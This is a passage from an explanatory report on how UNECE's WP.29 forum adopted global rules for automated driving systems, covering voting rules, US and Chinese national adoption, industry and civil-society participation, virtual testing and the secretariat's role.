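The two texts have few fixed pass-or-fail tests. They rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring of vehicles after sale, and a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Two competent authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case, so it matters a good deal which authority's conclusion counts.

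If the German authority approves an ADS under No. 185, Japan has to accept that approval without reassessing the safety case, and vice versa. Switzerland asked in January whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval. The United Kingdom replied that it applied only to those granting one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The approval covers the vehicle as a product, while national traffic law still determines where and when it may drive itself.

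The GTR adds little for the European Union and Japan. Both will have the same technical requirements through UN Regulation No. 185, which should also make it easy for them to meet their duties under the 1998 Agreement.

In the United States, a German approval will have no legal weight. NHTSA, which leads the US delegation, published the draft GTR in January. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the requirements were feasible, whether they conflicted with existing US safety standards and how they might affect innovation. The agency expected parties to start procedures to incorporate "parts or all of the GTR" and to explain in writing if they could not.

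By voting yes, the United States took on the duty to start such a procedure. If NHTSA turns the GTR into a US standard, manufacturers will certify their own systems, so they will be the first to judge their safety cases. If the United States has made no decision by 24 June 2027, it must submit a progress report within the following 60 days.

**China's** industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for ADS on 16 June 2026, eight days before AC.3 voted. The comment period closed on 24 June, the day of the vote. SESEC's *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the draft refers to the GTR but adds requirements for highways and urban expressways. The recommended starting date is 1 July 2027, and models that already have approval would have another 13 months.

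China's delegate had told GRVA in January that the national rule would be more detailed than the GTR. A European carmaker with an approval under No. 185 will therefore have done part of the work needed for China, but it must still meet the Chinese standard and go through the Chinese procedure. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expects the local requirements and the short timetable to raise costs.

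### Consensus compared with four-fifths

On paper, GTRs are far easier to stop than UN Regulations. A single objection from Norway or Nigeria, followed by a letter within 60 days, would have stopped the ADS GTR for the United States and China as well. In AC.1, which votes on UN Regulations, it takes eight votes to block a text if 35 parties vote.

In practice, a government has less reason to block a GTR than a new UN Regulation, which requires parties that don't opt out to admit products approved abroad. If a government dislikes a GTR, it can abstain and leave its own law unchanged, or vote yes and later explain why it won't adopt the text. It gains little from a veto unless it also wants to keep the GTR from other countries.

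The weak duty to adopt therefore makes consensus easier to reach, but it also makes a yes vote a weaker guide to a country's law. To find out what China or the United States requires, a manufacturer has to read the national rule. The 1958 Agreement is much more useful for selling the same vehicle in several countries, but only among those that have accepted its obligations. The 1998 Agreement gives the United States and China a common starting point that they would otherwise lack.

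The need for consensus probably affects how texts are drafted more than how countries vote. The ADS texts leave each country considerable room in how it assesses safety, which made it easier for countries with different certification systems to agree. But automated driving is also hard to reduce to a few standard tests, so the texts might have taken a similar approach under a four-fifths rule.

WP.29 has extended the informal group's mandate for three years, and the two voting rules could cause more trouble when governments start to amend the texts. AC.1 will be able to amend No. 185 with four-fifths of the votes, but a single objection in AC.3 could block the same change to the GTR, and the two texts would then no longer match. The United States and China have no vote in AC.1, but as long as the other governments want to keep the texts identical, they will have to take American and Chinese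 objections into account when they amend the Regulation.

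## What industry bodies and the UN secretariat do

Trade associations can't vote, but they speak at meetings, submit drafts, pay for tests and provide many of the people who run the informal working groups. UN staff prepare the meetings and publish the documents.

### How an organization gets in

The standard route for industry bodies to participate is consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council. Applications are due by 1 June each year. A 19-member committee reviews them and makes recommendations to the Council, which decides, according to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29)* (2019).

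In November 2017 WP.29 added a shorter route, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposals for amendments to the Rules of Procedure of the World Forum* (2017). An organization without consultative status can now apply to the WP.29 secretariat, naming the sessions and agenda items to which it wants to contribute. AC.2, the steering committee, decides at its next meeting, and any approval covers only specified sessions. The secretariat presented the change as a way to help organizations still waiting for consultative status, but the rule doesn't require applicants to have applied for that status.

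In June 2026, AC.2 authorised SAE China, the Chinese society of automotive engineers, to take part. It also provisionally invited IADS to sessions of GRVA, the working party on automated vehicles. The secretariat's summary on GlobalAutoRegs doesn't include the full name of IADS or a description of whom it represents.

Anyone may watch the sessions of WP.29 and its six working parties, which are public.

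### What it may do once inside

An organization with consultative standing can propose agenda items, submit papers and have its position recorded in the session report. Its experts can sit in the working parties, but only experts from governments that are full participants, or from the European Union, can chair them.

Industry staff often serve as secretaries of the informal working groups. For example, the task force that drafted the regulation on driver control assistance had a chair from NAMI, a Russian state research institute, and a secretary from AVERE, the European association for electromobility. The two presented the draft together in *Introduction of the Draft UN Regulation on Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS)* (Bocharov and Van Impe, 2024).

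The group that wrote the ADS rules had four secretaries, from OICA, the American Automotive Policy Council (AAPC), SAE International and JASIC, a Japanese standards centre that GlobalAutoRegs classes as a government agency. OICA had volunteered for the work. Secretaries also help to recruit participants. In November 2025, SAE International's representative invited WP.29's participants to join the roster of the informal group on AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2025).

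None of these posts carries a vote in AC.1 or AC.3, which consist entirely of representatives of the contracting parties.

Outside organizations also supply much of the technical evidence. UNECE notes that they often contribute data, sometimes pay for tests and analyses, and have drafted regulations at the request of technical experts. They may lobby the legislatures of participating governments. In 2019, between six and fifteen attended a typical session, and fewer attended the working parties and informal groups.

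### The main industry bodies

| Body | Whom it represents | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|
| OICA, International Organization of Motor Vehicle Manufacturers | Vehicle manufacturers | Helped run the ADS drafting group |
| CLEPA, European Association of Automotive Suppliers | European parts suppliers | Wrote papers on the ADS rules with OICA |
| IMMA, International Motorcycle Manufacturers Association | Motorcycle manufacturers | Commented on rules for light automated vehicles |
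| GTB, International Automotive Lighting and Light-signalling Expert Group | Lighting specialists | Commented on marker lamps for automated vehicles |
| ETRTO, European Tyre and Rim Technical Organisation | Tyre and rim makers | Joined a workshop on virtual testing |

Some of these bodies do preparatory work that the working parties need. In September 2026, GTB suspended its work on two technical questions about lamps until it had more data, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those questions will presumably remain open until then unless a government takes them up.

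CITA, the vehicle inspection association, has an even larger role under the 1997 Agreement. It has regularly helped to write and update the UN Rules on periodic inspections, in which its members have an interest.

### From OICA's advice to 92 amendments

In March 2022 OICA's representative advised WP.29 to review its regulations and GTRs, because they might refer to a driver and so not suit driverless vehicles. The European Commission agreed. The United States suggested first identifying the rules concerned and then examining their provisions and tests. WP.29 asked all its working parties to screen their rules by March 2023, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026).

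The screening produced 93 proposed amendments, which France presented in a report in March 2026 while some were still under review. AC.1 adopted 92 in June.

OICA deserves only part of the credit for the amendments. GRVA's chair replied at the 2022 meeting that AC.2 had already discussed the need for a review and was working out a coordinated approach. OICA had also offered advice rather than a draft, so the adopted amendments can't be compared with any original industry wording. Governments decided how to organise the review, and expert groups and working parties spent four years turning it into legal text.

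### Industry and the ADS rules

OICA and CLEPA also submitted papers on the ADS rules. In December 2024 they commented jointly on the types of ADS feature, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. In an October 2025 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, they proposed using the ADS regulation as another way to assess a vehicle's stability.

OICA welcomed the drafts in January and March 2026 and the adopted texts in June. It said it supported the 1958 and 1998 frameworks equally and wanted their technical requirements to stay aligned. Together with CLEPA, it praised the rules for combining a high level of safety with flexibility for innovation.

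Industry clearly likes the result, but that doesn't prove it got its way, because the safety-case approach suited governments too. A remark by the US representative is better evidence of industry influence. After the vote, he thanked GRVA's chair and the AAPC, an American carmakers' association, for "their leadership in the development of the regulations", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### OICA's proposal on virtual testing

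In September 2023 GRVA discussed allowing virtual testing, in which a computer simulation replaces a physical test, for automatic emergency braking in cars under UN Regulation No. 152. France presented its views, OICA commented, and France invited the experts to a workshop in Paris (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2023)). The version that governments eventually adopted permits simulation as an alternative (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2024)).

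GRVA approved a similar change for heavy vehicles in June 2025. In November France proposed general guidelines, so that each regulation would not need its own solution. Up to 55 people attended a workshop on the subject in May 2026, including representatives of OICA, CLEPA and ETRTO. Most wanted to start from the latest ADS rules instead of the braking regulation, and the group agreed that virtual testing should remain an alternative to physical testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

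By November 2026 there were two approaches on the table, one from the United Kingdom and the European Commission and one from OICA, which favours what it calls a "multi-layer approach". Participants asked for written contributions to improve the British and Commission proposal, GlobalAutoRegs reports, so that text will probably be the basis for further work. OICA may still influence it, since several important questions remain open:

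- what qualifications authorities and testing laboratories need;
- how to grade the credibility of a simulation;
- how to deal with uncertainty and safety margins.

The answers will affect how much a safety assessment relies on models supplied by the manufacturer, and how well an authority can check those models. The experts expect to report back at WP.29's 201st session, the first of 2027.

### IMMA declines to lead

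Industry bodies can also decline to lead work. In March 2026 WP.29 discussed whether to review its rules for automated vehicles in categories L6 and L7, which are light four-wheelers such as quadricycles. IMMA replied that its members did not make automated vehicles in these categories and that it saw no urgent need for amendments. It said it could not lead the work but wanted to be consulted, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026).

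IMMA did not have to lead, and any government could do so instead. But someone has to organise work on a new subject, and a trade association has little reason to assign staff to rules for products its members don't sell. A company outside IMMA that wants to build such a vehicle may have to find a government willing to take up the subject.

### Motorists and animals

Sentient Futures, the nonprofit that wanted the ADS rules to count animals as road users, brought its proposal to GRVA in May 2026, a month before the vote. The experts pointed out that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviours. They left the definition for further study after the vote.

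The outcome was modest, but a small organization with an unusual proposal got a hearing at the meeting that finalised the text. It might have had more effect if it had taken part while the informal group was still settling its definitions.

Six days after the vote, the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, published *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). In it, the FIA's advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called for close monitoring of automated vehicles on the road, argued that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and warned that drivers confuse assistance systems with self-driving ones.

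The new rules already require manufacturers to monitor their systems in service and to give users clear guidance. National law largely governs liability, so the FIA will have to argue much of its case to individual governments. The FIA also plans to have its member clubs teach drivers what automated systems can and cannot do.

### Does industry have too much influence?

Manufacturers can bring far more people, data and time to WP.29 than consumer or safety groups. The ADS group alone held 35 meetings in two years. A carmaker can assign engineers to follow this work as part of their jobs, whereas a charity may have one person covering all of road safety. Manufacturers also hold most of the test results on their own systems, so it is hard for anyone else to challenge claims about what is technically feasible.

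A list of participants on GlobalAutoRegs includes dozens of individual carmakers and suppliers, as well as their trade associations, but only around two dozen groups concerned with consumers, pedestrians, blind people, road safety or the environment. The list is a rough guide to the imbalance, because it has built up over many years (it still includes Takata, the bankrupt airbag maker) and doesn't show who attends regularly or has any influence.

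Defenders of industry's role in WP.29 usually point out, correctly, that governments hold every vote, the papers are public and regulators need industry's data. Governments can reject or rewrite anything a trade association proposes, and without manufacturers' data they could easily write tests that are impractical or miss the real risks.

This defence is weaker for drafting, because the experts have usually settled the text before AC.1 or AC.3 votes, often in groups whose secretaries come from industry. Public papers help only those with the time and expertise to read them. A government with its own laboratories can check industry's figures, but many smaller parties probably can't.

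There is little evidence of how much industry participation changes the regulations. Session reports record who spoke and who submitted a paper, but they rarely show whose wording was kept or which proposals were dropped before anyone submitted a paper. The cases above show that industry bodies help set the agenda and run the drafting, but not that manufacturers have obtained weaker safety rules than governments would otherwise have written.

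### What the secretariat does

WP.29's secretariat is part of UNECE's Sustainable Transport Division. Its staff draw up the agenda with AC.2 and must send it out at least six weeks before a session. The main documents are due by the same deadline. The staff also write the session reports, which WP.29 adopts at the end of its own sessions. This is a considerable amount of work, as WP.29, its committees and its working parties met for a total of 54.5 days in 2019.

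The secretariat also turns informal papers into official documents. In March 2026, WP.29 asked it to issue the ADS drafts, which were still informal papers, with official symbols for the June vote. During sessions, it helps delegates follow the rules of procedure. The voting committees are responsible for checking that a draft is consistent with the relevant agreement.

The staff have no vote, but they can influence how the work runs. They advise the chair on whether to allow informal papers, for example, and can decide with AC.2 to cancel a session if there is too little on the agenda or too few delegates have registered.

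Each working party has its own secretary from UNECE. GRVA's is François Guichard, who also explains its work to the public. In an interview for Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), he called the new GTR the "world's first global framework to legally enable fully autonomous vehicles". This somewhat overstates the GTR's effect, since countries may still decide not to adopt it.

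WP.29 as a whole also has a secretary. A new one took over in 2026, and AC.2 welcomed them in June, but the published summary of its decisions doesn't include their name.

Governments sometimes provide services that the secretariat would otherwise have to organise. Germany, for example, paid for the development and trial run of DETA, a UNECE database referred to in the 1958 Agreement, and was hosting it in 2019. Authorities can use DETA to share approval documents, and 23 of them had uploaded about 153,300 approvals by November 2026.

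### The depositary and the UN's lawyers

After a vote on a new regulation or GTR, the committee asks the secretariat to forward the text to the UN Secretary-General. As depositary of the agreements, the Secretary-General keeps the official texts, receives governments' instruments and objections, and notifies the other parties. The role is formal, and he cannot reject a regulation because he disagrees with its contents.

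The six-month objection period starts with the notice, so the time this paperwork takes affects when a rule can enter into force. For the ADS regulation, the notice came five weeks after the vote.

The UN Office of Legal Affairs handles the depositary's treaty work and advises on legal questions about the agreements. Governments decide what the agreements contain, and they left out proxy voting although the Office's advice on it was favourable.
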